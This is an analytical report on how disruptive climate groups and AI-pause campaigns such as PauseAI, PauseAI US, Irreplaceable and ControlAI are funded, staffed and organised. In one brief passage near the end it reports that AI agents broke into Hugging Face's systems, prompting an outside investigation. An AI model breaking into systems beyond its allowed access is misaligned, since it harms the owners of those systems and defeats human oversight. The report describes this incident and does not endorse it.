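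The fund has already survived the loss of its first patron, Getty. In October 2022, Getty publicly applauded the protest in which two young activists threw soup at the glass over Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*. But Getty had wanted to support street gatherings of all kinds, and told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the narrower focus on certain kinds of activism "just didn't align with my values". Getty and Ezzy left the board in 2023. The fund's income fell by a fifth that year and regained most of that loss in 2024.

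### Who received the money

Just Stop Oil, the British group behind the soup protest, is the fund's best-known recipient. The fund gave it more than $1 million in seed funding for its launch in April 2022. The group demanded an end to new oil and gas licenses in the North Sea. The fund also supplied most of the seed funding for the A22 Network, which links Just Stop Oil with similar groups such as Ultima Generazione in Italy and Stopp Oljeletinga in Norway. The network now supports itself, according to the fund.

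These are the clearest examples so far of groups that received money before they grew. But they built on existing work, copying the methods of Insulate Britain, an earlier campaign of road blockades.

The Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that the fund covered roughly 90% of Just Stop Oil's first-year budget and 50% of its second. That is hard to reconcile with the fund's own figures. The fund says Just Stop Oil spent about $6.3 million between its launch and July 2024, and $1 million is 16% of that. Either the fund gave far more than $1 million, or the group soon found other donors and the percentages are too high.

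In 2024 about 36% of the grant money went abroad, mostly to Europe. The public return names only the US recipients:

| Largest US recipients, 2024 | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| International Center on Nonviolent Conflict | $652,000 | Recruitment and training |
| Climate Defiance (two entities) | $493,292 | Building a base of supporters |
| Center for the Working Poor | $406,000 | Research |
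| Oil and Gas Action Network | $365,000 | Recruitment and training |
| New York Communities for Change (two entities) | $230,000 | Recruitment, training and space |
| Ayni Institute | $163,000 | Training |

Climate Defiance, which confronts politicians at public events, is the only group in the table known mainly for disruption. Most of the others train or support activists. Paul Engler and Carlos Saavedra lead the fund's incubator, and their organizations, the Center for the Working Poor and Ayni, together received 13% of all the fund's grants that year.

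The Climate Emergency Fund's grants equaled 0.07% of the about $6 billion that foundations worldwide gave to cut emissions in 2024. A few other donors, such as the Equation Campaign and the Movements' Trust, also sometimes support disruptive groups. The fund estimates that $12 million a year would meet the needs of the whole disruptive climate movement, less than half of what Beyond Coal once spent.

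### Does disruption pay?

The fund's main evidence is press coverage. Its median disruptive grantee generated about 3 news stories per $1,000, compared with about 0.1 for its median non-disruptive grantee. However, the fund chose both sets of grantees, and hostile stories count the same as friendly ones. Its estimates of emissions saved are much weaker evidence. It credits Just Stop Oil with 10% of the Labour Party's decision to stop issuing new licenses, which works out at 27 tons of carbon per dollar. Nobody knows the right percentage, and at 1% the estimate would be under 3 tons.

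The best test of disruptive protest would be independent and would measure public support separately from attention. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, surveyed the same British people before and after Just Stop Oil blocked a motorway. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. Some of the researchers worked at Social Change Lab, which the Climate Emergency Fund supports, so the study is not fully independent.

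The main objection is that disruption turns people against the protesters. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) found in experiments that people who read about or watched protests supported the movement less when it used extreme tactics such as blocking highways. Both results can be true. A donor has a better case for funding disruption when the public already agrees with the demand and politicians are ignoring it than when the public still needs persuading.

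### Pressure in 2025 and 2026

The fund's income fell by about 16% in 2025, according to its consolidated accounts. It kept its grants above $4 million by spending $494,000 more than it received, and its cash dropped from $1.46 million to $0.55 million. Its year-end net assets would cover about three months of spending, and almost a third of them were pledges that donors had not yet paid. This is a serious risk for grantees, because the fund often covers 50% to 95% of their running costs.

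Donors had become more nervous. The Climate Emergency Fund says the number of anonymous donations rose by 5,000% in a year, but it doesn't give the starting number, which may have been very low. It attributed the rise to a political climate more hostile to activists and warned of growing threats against nonprofits.

The legal pressure fell mainly on the protesters. In July 2024 a British court sentenced five Just Stop Oil activists to four or five years in prison for planning to block a motorway, although judges later shortened some sentences. The group disbanded in 2025. It could present this as a victory because Labour had by then adopted its main demand, but more than 3,000 arrests must have made it harder to recruit volunteers. In Australia, police used tough new protest laws against people who joined Rising Tide's kayak blockade of a coal port, but courts struck the laws down.

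Grantees reported mobilizing 110,000 people in 2025, up from 61,000 the year before, while press mentions fell from 80,000 to 62,000. These are the groups' own counts. Larger and calmer protests may have replaced some of the stunts, or editors may have grown tired of stunts.

Philip Eubanks took over as executive director in March 2026 and wants to raise the budget from about $5 million to $20 million a year. The incubator is coaching four new teams, and Sunrise co-founder Varshini Prakash is now one of its leaders. The fund has also chosen data centers that run on fossil fuels as a new target, which it thinks could set off the next mass climate movement.

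### Who pays for disruptive AI protest?

There seems to be no equivalent fund for protest against AI. The Climate Emergency Fund's work on data centers comes closest, but people can oppose a gas-powered data center without objecting to AI itself. A group that mainly fears human extinction would be an unusual applicant to the fund.

Stop AI, whose members have blocked company entrances, appears to rely on individual donations and volunteer work. Its main donors and the amounts they give are not publicly known, so it is impossible to judge how much it depends on any one of them. Sympathizers have urged people in AI safety to donate so that more of its activists can work full-time, which suggests that it most lacks money for wages.

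A donor could copy the climate fund's legal arrangements fairly easily. An AI group would need charity status or a fiscal sponsor willing to take responsibility for it, and the grants could pay only for the legal parts of each campaign. The original $600,000 would cover almost seven grants at the fund's 2025 average, but there may not be seven suitable AI groups. The climate fund started after Extinction Rebellion had produced local chapters that could use the money, and it still turns away applicants it considers promising.

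Getty's family had sold its oil company in 1984, while several of the wealthiest donors to AI safety have held stakes in AI companies. Those donors might still pay for protests outside the companies' offices, but they have more to lose financially than Getty did.

Many activists are also reluctant to take drastic measures. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates think the danger is and how open they are to such measures. At the time, Elliot Callender, 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. A hunger strike costs almost nothing, so a new fund would do more for people who want to organize blockades or train others. So far there are few such people.

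## PauseAI and its national chapters: money and staff since 2023

PauseAI keeps to lawful protest and has found an institutional donor, which Stop AI apparently has not. Its finances are confusing because several organizations use the name. Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in May 2023 as a server on the chat service Discord, and registered a Dutch foundation, Stichting PauseAI, in February 2024. Many people call this foundation PauseAI Global. It has had Dutch charity status since the day it began, and its three board members are unpaid, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information*.

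PauseAI US is a separate 501(c)(3) in San Francisco, with its own donors and staff under Holly Elmore. None of its money appears in the Dutch foundation's figures. The other national chapters belong to a federation that the foundation leads, and their independence varies. PauseAI France has its own payroll, volunteers in Australia have set up a nonprofit, and the foundation was still funding PauseAI UK in the first half of 2026.

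### €715,000 received, under $600,000 spent

Two totals for the Dutch foundation seem to contradict each other. In June 2026, da Rui and Fournes wrote that PauseAI had operated on less than $600,000 since 2023. But the foundation had reported about €715,000 (roughly $800,000) in donations by December 2025, according to the *PauseAI* entry in Longterm Wiki, an online database.

The larger figure is most likely income and the smaller one spending. PauseAI's funding page reportedly lists €422,961 from the Future of Life Institute in 2025, or 59% of all donations to that point. This was probably a $500,000 grant, since $500,000 was worth about that much in euros when PauseAI announced the institute's support in September 2025. Much of the money would still have been unspent at the end of the year.

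On that reading, PauseAI had at least $200,000 left in June 2026, when it expected to run out of money in four months. To run out that soon, it would have had to spend about $50,000 a month, or $600,000 a year. That is three times its average since 2023 and twice what it says it needs to survive. Spending did rise after the grant, but perhaps not by that much. Some of the €715,000 may have been promised but not yet paid, or may have gone to chapters and not been counted in the $600,000.

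The foundation's first accounts, which were due by the end of June 2026, cover February 2024 to the end of 2025 as a single period. Their combined total can't show how much spending rose after the institute's grant.

| PauseAI (Dutch foundation) | Income | Spending | Paid staff | Main donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to mid-2025 | At most about €292,000 | not given | Two contractors by mid-2025 | not given |
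| Late 2025 | €422,961 from one donor, plus smaller gifts | not given | Four posts advertised | Future of Life Institute |
| First half of 2026 | not given | Under $600,000 in total since 2023 | Executive team and several country organizers | not given |

The €292,000 is the total that donors other than the institute had given by December 2025. That averages less than €120,000 a year over the two and a half years since PauseAI began. PauseAI says in its roadmap that it also won free advertising worth up to $10,000 a month from Google, which owns one of the main companies PauseAI protests against. If PauseAI used the full amount, a year of this advertising was worth about as much as its average annual donations from everyone but the institute.

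### From a chat server to an executive team

In the first two years, volunteers did nearly all the work. Individual volunteers started national groups by handing out flyers or writing to politicians, and most had never organized anything before. Some groups ended when one or two people got busy or moved away. By the time of the roadmap, the foundation had given volunteers' projects small grants totaling more than €40,000.

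PauseAI hired two contractors in time for its first training conference, in June 2025. After the Future of Life Institute's grant, it advertised for a policy director, a community manager and leaders for the British and French chapters. It replaced its leadership in December 2025. Meindertsma stayed on the board, and Maxime Fournes became chief executive. Fournes had worked in deep learning for about ten years, then spent two years as a full-time unpaid volunteer, mostly building PauseAI France.

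Three people now hold the main executive posts:

- Fournes leads the organization and answers to the board.
- Irina Tavera, the organizing director, works with the chapters. The roadmap describes this job as helping volunteers become more effective, organizing events, building alliances and raising money.
- Jonathan Moody, the communications director, handles important press requests and keeps the groups' messages consistent.

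PauseAI also lists a software team lead, Anthony Bailey, on its leadership team, but the list doesn't show who is paid. The national organizers help start local groups and coach the people who run them. PauseAI seems to have no policy director, since it put that post on its list of future hires in June 2026, nine months after advertising it. It may have failed to find a suitable person or decided that other posts were more urgent.

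Chapters adopt the federation's mission statement, public positions and code of conduct, and otherwise run their own work. Senior volunteers advise through a council but no longer help make decisions. PauseAI is taking ownership of the web domains and social media accounts that chapters use, so that it could withdraw them from a chapter that abandoned its message. This costs little and protects the name, but it doesn't oblige PauseAI to fund the chapters, and most will have to raise their own money.

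Some volunteers receive small stipends. For 2026, PauseAI tried to raise €21,000, less than most full-time salaries, to pay at least ten of them €175 a month. The stipend is far below a living wage, but PauseAI argues that it allows someone who had been volunteering a few hours on weekends to lead a chapter.

### What the chapters cost

PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 (roughly $130,000) a year. The Dutch foundation covered this until mid-2026, so adding it to the foundation's spending would count it twice. *One year of PauseAI UK* reported that the foundation could pay only until the end of June and that the chapter had no money of its own after that. One reader calculated that the chapter had about a month to raise £25,000, enough for one more quarter.

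PauseAI France is the first chapter to support itself. By June 2026 it had more than 100 paying members and had launched ten local groups since the previous December. Unless its membership fees are high, most of its income must come from other donors, because 100 members paying €10 a month would bring in €12,000 a year, well short of one full-time salary.

In Germany, full-time volunteers have done much of PauseAI's work. The German chapter briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag and gathered 152 professors' signatures on a call for limits on dangerous AI. One volunteer wrote in reply to da Rui and Fournes that he had attended PauseAI's Brussels conference in February 2026, quit his job as a software developer and worked for the movement full-time from March. The work of such volunteers is worth tens of thousands of euros a year to PauseAI, but they may have to leave when their savings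 run out.

### PauseAI US

Elmore began as a lone organizer. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, she recalls that gifts of about $400 to $10,000 from individual donors let her quit her job. After she incorporated PauseAI US, it received several early grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major source of money for AI safety, financed by the investor Jaan Tallinn. It then got nothing in the fund's main 2024 round. That November, PauseAI US (2024) told donors that its money would last only until the end of the year.

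PauseAI US had a budget of around $295,000 a year. Events cost $7,500 to $15,000, and everything else besides salaries cost about $24,000. The remaining $260,000, nearly 90% of the total, paid three people. Holly Elmore ran the group, Lee Green had just arrived to handle operations and legal compliance, and Felix De Simone lobbied Congress and taught volunteers to contact their representatives.

PauseAI US said the appeal raised $100,000, more than a third of what it needed for 2025. One donor, Greg Colbourn, gave $90,000 of that as one bitcoin. He was disappointed that the large AI safety donors still spent overwhelmingly on technical research. Manifund, a funding website, acted as fiscal sponsor until PauseAI US got its own charity status.

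| PauseAI US | Income | Spending | Paid staff | Main donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $288,319 | not given | 3 | Survival and Flourishing Fund (early grants) |
| 2025 | not given | About $295,000 planned | not given | Greg Colbourn (gift made in November 2024) |
| 2026 | At least $200,000 | not given | 3 | Future of Life Institute |

The 2024 income comes from the group's Form 990, as recorded by Longterm Wiki. The 2026 figure is a grant for public awareness and community engagement, listed in the Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026). It would cover about eight months at the 2024 budget. The institute is the largest known donor to both PauseAI and PauseAI US, which are legally separate, and if it withdrew, both would be in financial trouble at the same time.

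It is unclear why the Survival and Flourishing Fund turned the group down. Some commenters on the appeal suspected a conflict of interest, because Tallinn had invested in DeepMind and Anthropic. Others replied that he generally doesn't vote on the fund's grants, and one doubted that he delegates those decisions because of his investments. Elmore thought the fund's evaluators might favor the industry more than they realized. Nobody in the exchange had evidence about this decision, and the evaluators may have thought the group was a poor use of money.

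PauseAI US still had three employees in mid-2026. Alvaro Cuba, a development director, had joined Elmore and De Simone, and Green was no longer on the staff. The group's activity grew much more than its staff. De Simone had spoken to 16 congressional offices by November 2024, and PauseAI US has since counted 194 meetings with lawmakers, over 5,000 calls and emails, and more than 50 local groups in 25 states. With about 17 local groups per employee, the national office can't be giving most of them much regular coaching.

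The group still had to raise money separately for small purchases. It asked for $10,000 for two years' use of software that would let supporters call their representatives from its website and record the calls automatically. It had been talking people through the steps and using an online form to count their calls. Nine supporters gave a total of $6,375 toward this.

### Three budgets for PauseAI

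In June 2026, PauseAI asked donors to choose among three yearly budgets and called the smallest "survival". The budgets cover the Dutch foundation and its federation, not PauseAI US.

| Yearly budget | Staff | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | The existing executive team | Two training conferences a year at their current size |
| About $1 million | Also directors of operations, policy and fundraising, and two regional organizers | Larger conferences, seed funding for chapters, expansion in Asia |
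| About $3.5 million | Five regional organizers instead of two, senior public affairs staff, a content team and a chief of staff | Paid campaigns, much larger conferences, about ten times as much money for chapters |

The policy director would make PauseAI's demands more rigorous and plan volunteer lobbying. The fundraising director would aim to ensure that PauseAI is "never again one grant away from closing". With $3.5 million, public affairs staff in places such as the UK and the EU would press several governments for the same thing at once, and the chief of staff would try to keep the organization working as it grew.

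Even the middle budget of $1 million would leave the chapters with little. The $3.5 million budget is supposed to give them about ten times as much, but it also has to cover a much bigger staff and paid advertising. If chapters got as much as $2 million of the larger budget, they would get about $200,000 of the middle one. Split evenly among fifteen national groups, that is about $13,000 each, or a tenth of what PauseAI UK costs.

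Under the earlier roadmap, the first €200,000 would have paid for a social media director, a video creator, a web designer and more advertising, with extra money for chapter leaders only at €1.2 million or more. The new plan adds regional organizers and chapter funding at the second level and paid campaigns at the third. PauseAI now puts organizing ahead of reaching a larger audience, in line with Han's research.

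Fournes is more than 80% confident that ten times the resources would let PauseAI build a large and effective movement within two years. No group in AI safety has yet grown that way, so there is little to check the estimate against.

### What happened after October

PauseAI was still operating after its October deadline. On 21 November 2026, people marched from the BBC's headquarters in London to the prime minister's office on Downing Street to demand limits on AI. Anadolu Agency's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reports that PauseAI organized the march and that hundreds took part. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* puts the crowd at about 1,000, most of them young.

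It is not publicly known how PauseAI paid its costs after October. It may have found new donors or cut its staff, or the British chapter may have raised the money for the march on its own. The march is evidence that volunteers were still active, but not that the executive team was still being paid. In a roundup published four days after the march, Gates wrote that grassroots groups needed more money within weeks. As of early December 2026, PauseAI is still operating, but there is no public evidence that it has secured even the $300,000 a year it needs to survive.

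### Is money the limit?

PauseAI says it is limited by a lack of money rather than a shortage of willing people. About 200 people apply to volunteer every month, and a one-hour conversation with each would take about 200 hours, more than one full-time job, before anyone trained them or found them something to do. It is plausible that a small team can't keep up, although da Rui and Fournes say some chapters can take in everyone who applies.

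PauseAI has not published how many applicants stay on as active volunteers. The roadmap listed over 2,000 members on Discord and just over 100 volunteers, about 5%. At that rate, 200 applicants a month would yield 10 volunteers. The real rate is probably higher, because applying takes more commitment than joining a Discord server. PauseAI had no way to count participation until early 2026, when it introduced a tool for emailing politicians.

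PauseAI's membership figures are also of limited use. It has claimed that more than 1,000 people have joined, but its September 2025 announcement put membership at over 600, so it must have been counting different things.

Volunteers' accounts of the support they get are better evidence. One in Australia spent about six hours on a first email to a politician and then handled the first meeting badly. New volunteers there now get sample emails and can take an experienced colleague to the meeting. This help lets volunteers do more, but someone needs time to provide it. In France some of that time is paid, while in Germany much of it comes from full-time volunteers. The chapters seem to be short of people who can organize full-time, and money is the most dependable way to get them, though not the only one.

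The London marches are a partial counterexample. About 300 people joined a march held jointly with other groups in February 2026. If the higher count for November is right, turnout more than tripled in nine months, while both the foundation and the British chapter were warning that they would run out of money. Even a count of several hundred would mean that turnout held up. Staff hired with the 2025 grant may have laid the groundwork, and the autumn's AI news surely helped. A single march needs much less steady staff work than a network of local groups, so a shortage of money probably limits PauseAI's organizing more than its mobilization.

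Money wasn't always what limited PauseAI. At the time of the roadmap, it had about €90,000 in the bank and was still planning to hire its first organizing director. A volunteer network with no managers can struggle to spend money well, which is one argument for giving the new executive team time to prove itself.

### Doubts about management and value

Some of the doubts concern the name PauseAI shares with PauseAI US. Dave Kasten, who has clashed publicly with Elmore, argued in a reply to da Rui and Fournes that donors could not judge PauseAI without knowing how closely its early history was tied to PauseAI US. He also accused Elmore of making unfair personal attacks on him and others in AI safety, which he said made the group hard to work with. Cuba answered that Elmore confronts people with the view that working for AI companies is morally wrong, and that the group's main priority is getting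 volunteers to meet congressional offices. Another reader found many of Elmore's posts appealing. PauseAI promised that Fournes would reply about the shared history when he returned from leave.

Kasten is hardly neutral, but legal separation won't protect either group's reputation if the public can't tell the two apart. A donor who dislikes one group may also refuse to fund the other. In an earlier discussion of *Where I am donating in 2024*, a commenter said PauseAI was likely to do more harm than good, "especially PauseAI US".

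Other doubts concern PauseAI's account of its own success. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that people who came to the February march worried about present-day harms ended up supporting a pause "of their own accord". One attendee disagreed, saying that the organizers had agreed on the pause demand before the march began and that people at the assembly afterward had listed their concerns. The attendee also complained that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned extinction. If this account is right, the march brought different groups together for a day but is weak evidence that PauseAI changes minds.

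A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety organization, suggested that people might agree with PauseAI's demand but not want to be associated with the group, because the Future of Life Institute's similar statement on superintelligence had attracted far more support. Fournes replied that the institute spent $17 million in 2024 and could reach many more people, and that some prominent scientists keep their distance from protest groups to look moderate. The commenter still thought PauseAI well worth funding and credited its French chapter with improving public debate on very little money.

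The hardest objection to answer is that PauseAI does not work in the US or China, whose companies build the most advanced AI (China's to a lesser extent). One potential donor liked PauseAI's approach but had not given for this reason. The donor guessed, without any data, that a treaty was about three times as likely to succeed if it began with American policymakers as with Australian ones. Volunteers answered that smaller countries trade with both powers and could propose a treaty without either appearing to give in.

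Even if the threefold penalty is right, PauseAI would be the better choice for a donor who thought it more than three times as effective per dollar as PauseAI US. Nobody has measured their relative effectiveness. PauseAI US reports local groups and meetings with lawmakers, while PauseAI reports applicants, national groups and people at marches. To compare them, a donor would first have to get both to report how many of their volunteers were still active after a year.

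## The newer AI slowdown campaigns of 2026

By the autumn of 2026, PauseAI was one of several groups campaigning to slow or stop AI, and some of the others had more money or better-known allies. Gates, who had earlier founded one of these groups, Humans in Control, described the main ones in the November roundup, mostly using their own unchecked descriptions. Gates thinks that grassroots work is arguably the most underfunded area in AI safety, given its urgency, and that few people in the field realize this.

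The groups have different demands and methods:

| Group | Main demand | Main kind of work | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A pause under an international treaty | Organizing and mobilization | Spent under $600,000 in its first three years |
| PauseAI US | The same | Organizing and volunteer lobbying | Three employees in mid-2026 |
| Irreplaceable | A freeze now, and federal law by 2030 | Mobilization | Walkout in 50 US cities and campuses |
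| Stop the AI Race | A pause by all the leading companies at once | Mobilization | Nearly 200 marchers in March 2026 |
| ControlAI | A ban on superintelligence | Insider advocacy | About ten times PauseAI's budget |

### After the Coxon resignation

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Within a week Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, had spoken publicly about the danger, and Amodei wrote that companies had to slow down. Irreplaceable quoted all three men on the web page for its October walkout.

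In *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*, Fournes urged people in AI safety to spend the next few days only contacting journalists and politicians, speaking out and joining protests. He added that PauseAI lacked capacity and needed volunteers. According to Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, one volunteer, Laiba Rehman, had already put her astrophysics degree on hold, and she helped organize an emergency protest after Coxon's warning.

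Coxon's public accusation was as clear a trigger event as any, but it didn't reliably produce crowds. The Dreamforce rally nine days later drew only about two dozen people. In March, nearly 200 had marched past the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in the "Stop the AI Race" demonstration, Coinlive's *San Francisco Streets Become A Stage For AI Opposition* (2026) reported. The March demonstration was on a Sunday and the September rally on a Thursday, which probably explains part of the difference. Sunrise was also much better prepared in 2018, with a call for newcomers two days after its sit-in and 25 hubs they could join.

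Michael Trazzi, who organized the March demonstration, wants each company to stop building more advanced systems if all the other major ones stop too. A chief executive can agree to this more easily than to stopping alone, but every company can agree and then wait for the others.

### Irreplaceable's five-year plan

Irreplaceable, which launched in August 2026, before Coxon resigned, has the broadest program of the new groups. According to KQED, its founders include leaders of civil rights organizations and national labor unions as well as climate activists. The group wants public control over AI ("a say"), a fairer share of its benefits ("a stake") and a slowdown that would prevent AI systems that pose existential risks. Only the slowdown resembles PauseAI's demand.

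Like Sunrise's founders, Irreplaceable's have set a stage for each year, which they describe in Irreplaceable's *Our Plan*:

| Year | What Irreplaceable intends to do |
|---|---|
| 2026 | Bring in millions of people who are angry about data centers, electric bills, layoffs and AI's effects on children |
| 2027 | Unite labor, consumer, child safety and climate groups behind a shared federal agenda |
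| 2028 | Press every politician seeking votes to endorse its three aims |
| 2029 | Push a new president and Congress to act within a hundred days |
| 2030 | Have binding regulations in place by January 1 |

The plan's timetable fits the American political calendar better than it addresses the fears of many activists. Rehman believes AI could cause human extinction within two years, and Fournes wrote in September about acting within days. A law that takes effect in 2030 would do little to reassure someone who shares those fears. Irreplaceable's slogan for the walkout, "Freeze AI Now!", also implies a much faster timetable than its plan.

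Starting with electric bills and layoffs addresses the problem Wiblin identified, that people worry about AI without making it a priority. A household can see a higher bill every month. But supporters who join over bills may settle for cheaper electricity and lose interest in the slowdown. A director of PauseAI's Australian chapter had a similar concern about members who cared little about extinction.

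Irreplaceable takes donations through ActBlue, a payment platform used by Democratic campaigns and progressive nonprofits. It also asks supporters to sign up for text messages, which may include requests for money and voter contact. Its website has a careers page, so it apparently plans to hire. Its first tax return is unlikely to appear before 2027, so outsiders cannot yet verify its income, its staff or its dependence on its largest funder.

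### What the walkout's partners could lend

Holding a walkout across 50 cities and campuses was a respectable start for a group about two months old. If every site had drawn as many people as San Francisco, the national total would have been about 1,200, though New York and Los Angeles may well have drawn more. By comparison, Step It Up, with six organizers, had more than 550 events planned within about a month of its launch in 2007.

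Irreplaceable compared its walkout to the campaign for a nuclear freeze, which brought a million people to Central Park in June 1982. By then, activists had spent about two years building local support, often through churches and existing peace groups. The United States and the Soviet Union never adopted the freeze, though they later signed treaties that cut their arsenals. The precedent suggests that a simple demand can achieve a lot, but that it may take years.

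Irreplaceable borrowed much of its reach from others. It listed 18 partners, including these:

- National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses
- Public Citizen, a consumer group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971, and Food & Water Watch, an environmental group
- Gen-Z for Change and Voters of Tomorrow, which work with young people
- Women's March and UltraViolet, which campaign for women's rights
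- Sunrise and Climate Defenders, from the climate movement
- Humans in Control and Stop the AI Race

The number slightly overstates the breadth of the coalition, because another partner, Schools Drop ICE, is a campaign of the Sunrise Movement.

Established partners can save a new group a lot of money. National Nurses United has more than 200,000 members, who already trust their union and read at least some of its email. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection spent $46 per name, and at that rate recruiting as many people would cost over $9 million. Partners can also lend experienced staff. Sunrise's charity employed 61 people during 2024, and if two of them spent a month on the walkout, Irreplaceable would get two months of skilled work that would not appear in its accounts.

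But becoming a partner doesn't commit an organization to any of this. A union can add its name to a website without emailing its members. If it emailed 200,000 members and one in a thousand came, that would be 200 people, several times the crowd in San Francisco. The small turnout in San Francisco suggests that most partners did little to bring people there, but it isn't evidence about the other 49 sites. The climate campaign 1Sky had a similar problem with its coalition.

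Some partners had touched on the subject before. *overview of recent international demonstrations against ai* describes a Sunrise chapter's action in which data centers' energy use and job losses to AI were minor themes. At the San Francisco walkout, one sign read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Groups like these treat AI as an extension of their existing campaigns over energy and work, and may not be interested in a treaty on superintelligence.

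The list of partners included neither PauseAI nor PauseAI US. Most of the listed groups are progressive, which helps with turnout on campuses but makes it harder to win over Republicans. Fournes told supporters in September to contact conservative politicians and journalists in particular, and called survival "a non-partisan issue". The two approaches could complement each other if Republicans don't come to see a freeze as a left-wing cause.

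Grace (2026), in *Memo*, proposed another new group, Firebell, which would try to grow without partners. Its members would endorse a statement that AI is an emergency for humanity and then recruit others. They might ring bells across a city at 8 p.m., or outside a laboratory when it takes a more dangerous step. Members would also get a private forum and guides to spreading the word, and might compete to bring in the most recruits. Mobilizing people this way would cost very little, but in November Grace was still asking readers whether they would join.

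### ControlAI's larger budget

ControlAI seems to have much more money than PauseAI. Fournes, the head of PauseAI, put ControlAI's operating budget at "an order of magnitude above ours". That suggests between $2 million and $6 million a year, depending on whether he meant PauseAI's average spending since 2023 or its higher rate of spending in 2026. PauseAI was asking for donations at the time, so his comparison is only a rough guide.

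Fournes called ControlAI's work "shallower" than PauseAI's, but said he didn't mean this as an insult. In his view, signatures and newsletter subscriptions are the visible top layer of a movement, and PauseAI builds the layer underneath by finding people who take responsibility for the issue and bring in their friends. He is happy to leave most dealings with policymakers to other groups. His contrast resembles Han's distinction between mobilizing and organizing, except that ControlAI also briefs lawmakers directly.

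A radical goal can't be the only thing keeping donors away from PauseAI, because donors give millions to ControlAI, whose *Superintelligent AI* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. They may prefer insider advocacy because a list of legislators is easier to assess than a network of volunteers, much as the Energy Foundation's donors preferred new laws they could count. ControlAI's demand is also somewhat narrower than a pause, since companies could keep improving systems that fall short of superintelligence.

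### Money from AI company shares

According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), Alexander Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compares to the yearly spending of four or five Gates Foundations. Berger runs Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety. He made this projection in September, and it depended on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares, which Anthropic did in November.

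A tiny fraction of the $40 billion would transform the grassroots groups. The largest of PauseAI's three proposed budgets, $3.5 million, is less than 0.01% of it. But Berger was describing giving to every cause, from medicine to the arts, and no major donor seems to have publicly promised any of the new money to grassroots AI work.

Existing grants suggest that funders would put research first. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, one of two organizations that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant, at least 60 times what PauseAI spent in its first three years. The difference isn't necessarily a mistake, because investigating a break-in by AI agents is valuable and requires expensive specialists. But grassroots groups could still get very little of a larger total if funders keep the same priorities.

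The largest funders may also be badly suited to starting new groups. *we need unhobbled donors* argues that large funders are reasonably good at writing second and third large checks to proven organizations but struggle with new projects, which require quick decisions and a high tolerance for failure. It urges small donors to fund those projects early. Sunrise's history fits this argument, since the Packard Foundation's first listed grants to it came only after the Pelosi sit-in. An AI company employee who had just sold some shares could in principle fund a local organizer within a week.

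Some of the money has gone to elections instead. In 2025 Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes AI regulation, launched with more than $100 million from technology investors and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the committee had disclosed no new donations for the latest quarter, while committees that favor AI safety had become a major source of funding. Some donors are therefore willing to spend heavily on AI politics, but campaign committees close or shrink after the vote, and a group trying to coach chapter leaders usually can't apply to them for a grant.

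Tax law will probably push more of the new money toward 501(c)(3) charities, because a donor who gives them shares can usually deduct the full value, including untaxed gains. Charities can train volunteers and hold marches, so this hinders that work only slightly. It matters more for work like Irreplaceable's 2028 campaign, because charities can't support or oppose candidates.

Employees often have to wait several months after a listing before they can sell their shares, but Gates wrote that grassroots groups needed money within weeks. Answering questions about PauseAI's June appeal, Fournes said that a new donation would fund the group for two more months, which would have been enough to last until about December. If the money ran out, he planned to go back to running the group with volunteers. Gates also warned that groups short of money can become too cautious to act on good opportunities,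 and that they need time to turn a donation into results.

AI shares could also lose most of their value before their owners give much away. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose around 80% of their value within two years. A commenter on the draft quoted a 10% estimate from Claude, Anthropic's own model, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the largest existing donors to AI safety, also have much of their wealth tied to AI. If so, a crash would hurt existing and new funders at once.

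### Would the money compromise a pause group?

Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruists' ties to AI companies leave them badly placed to stop the industry, and that they are too willing to let AI take over from humanity. Williams wants humanists to take the lead instead. The worry applies especially to pause groups, because a donor who still owns Anthropic shares will probably lose money if a pause succeeds. Even if the donor asks for nothing in return, a director with salaries to pay might choose to protest outside a different company.

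Donors' interests can also damage a group's reputation without changing its policy. The Sierra Club lost some members' trust when they learned it had taken money from the gas industry. A pause group that quietly took money from the AI industry would run the same risk, and its opponents on both sides would welcome the news.

Donors can sell their shares before giving cash, which leaves them with no further stake in the company's price, and the group keeps the money even if the shares later collapse. 350.org, for example, campaigned against an oil pipeline with support from foundations built on an oil fortune. Some AI company employees also openly want a slowdown. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, wrote in September that "we need to slow down", and it would be odd to assume that a donation from someone with that view was meant to weaken the demand for a slowdown.

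Tallinn, who has invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic, says AI would have advanced at nearly the same speed without his money, though he accepts that the criticism has some merit. This defense of his investments doesn't settle whether a group he funds would feel free to criticize the companies he partly owns.

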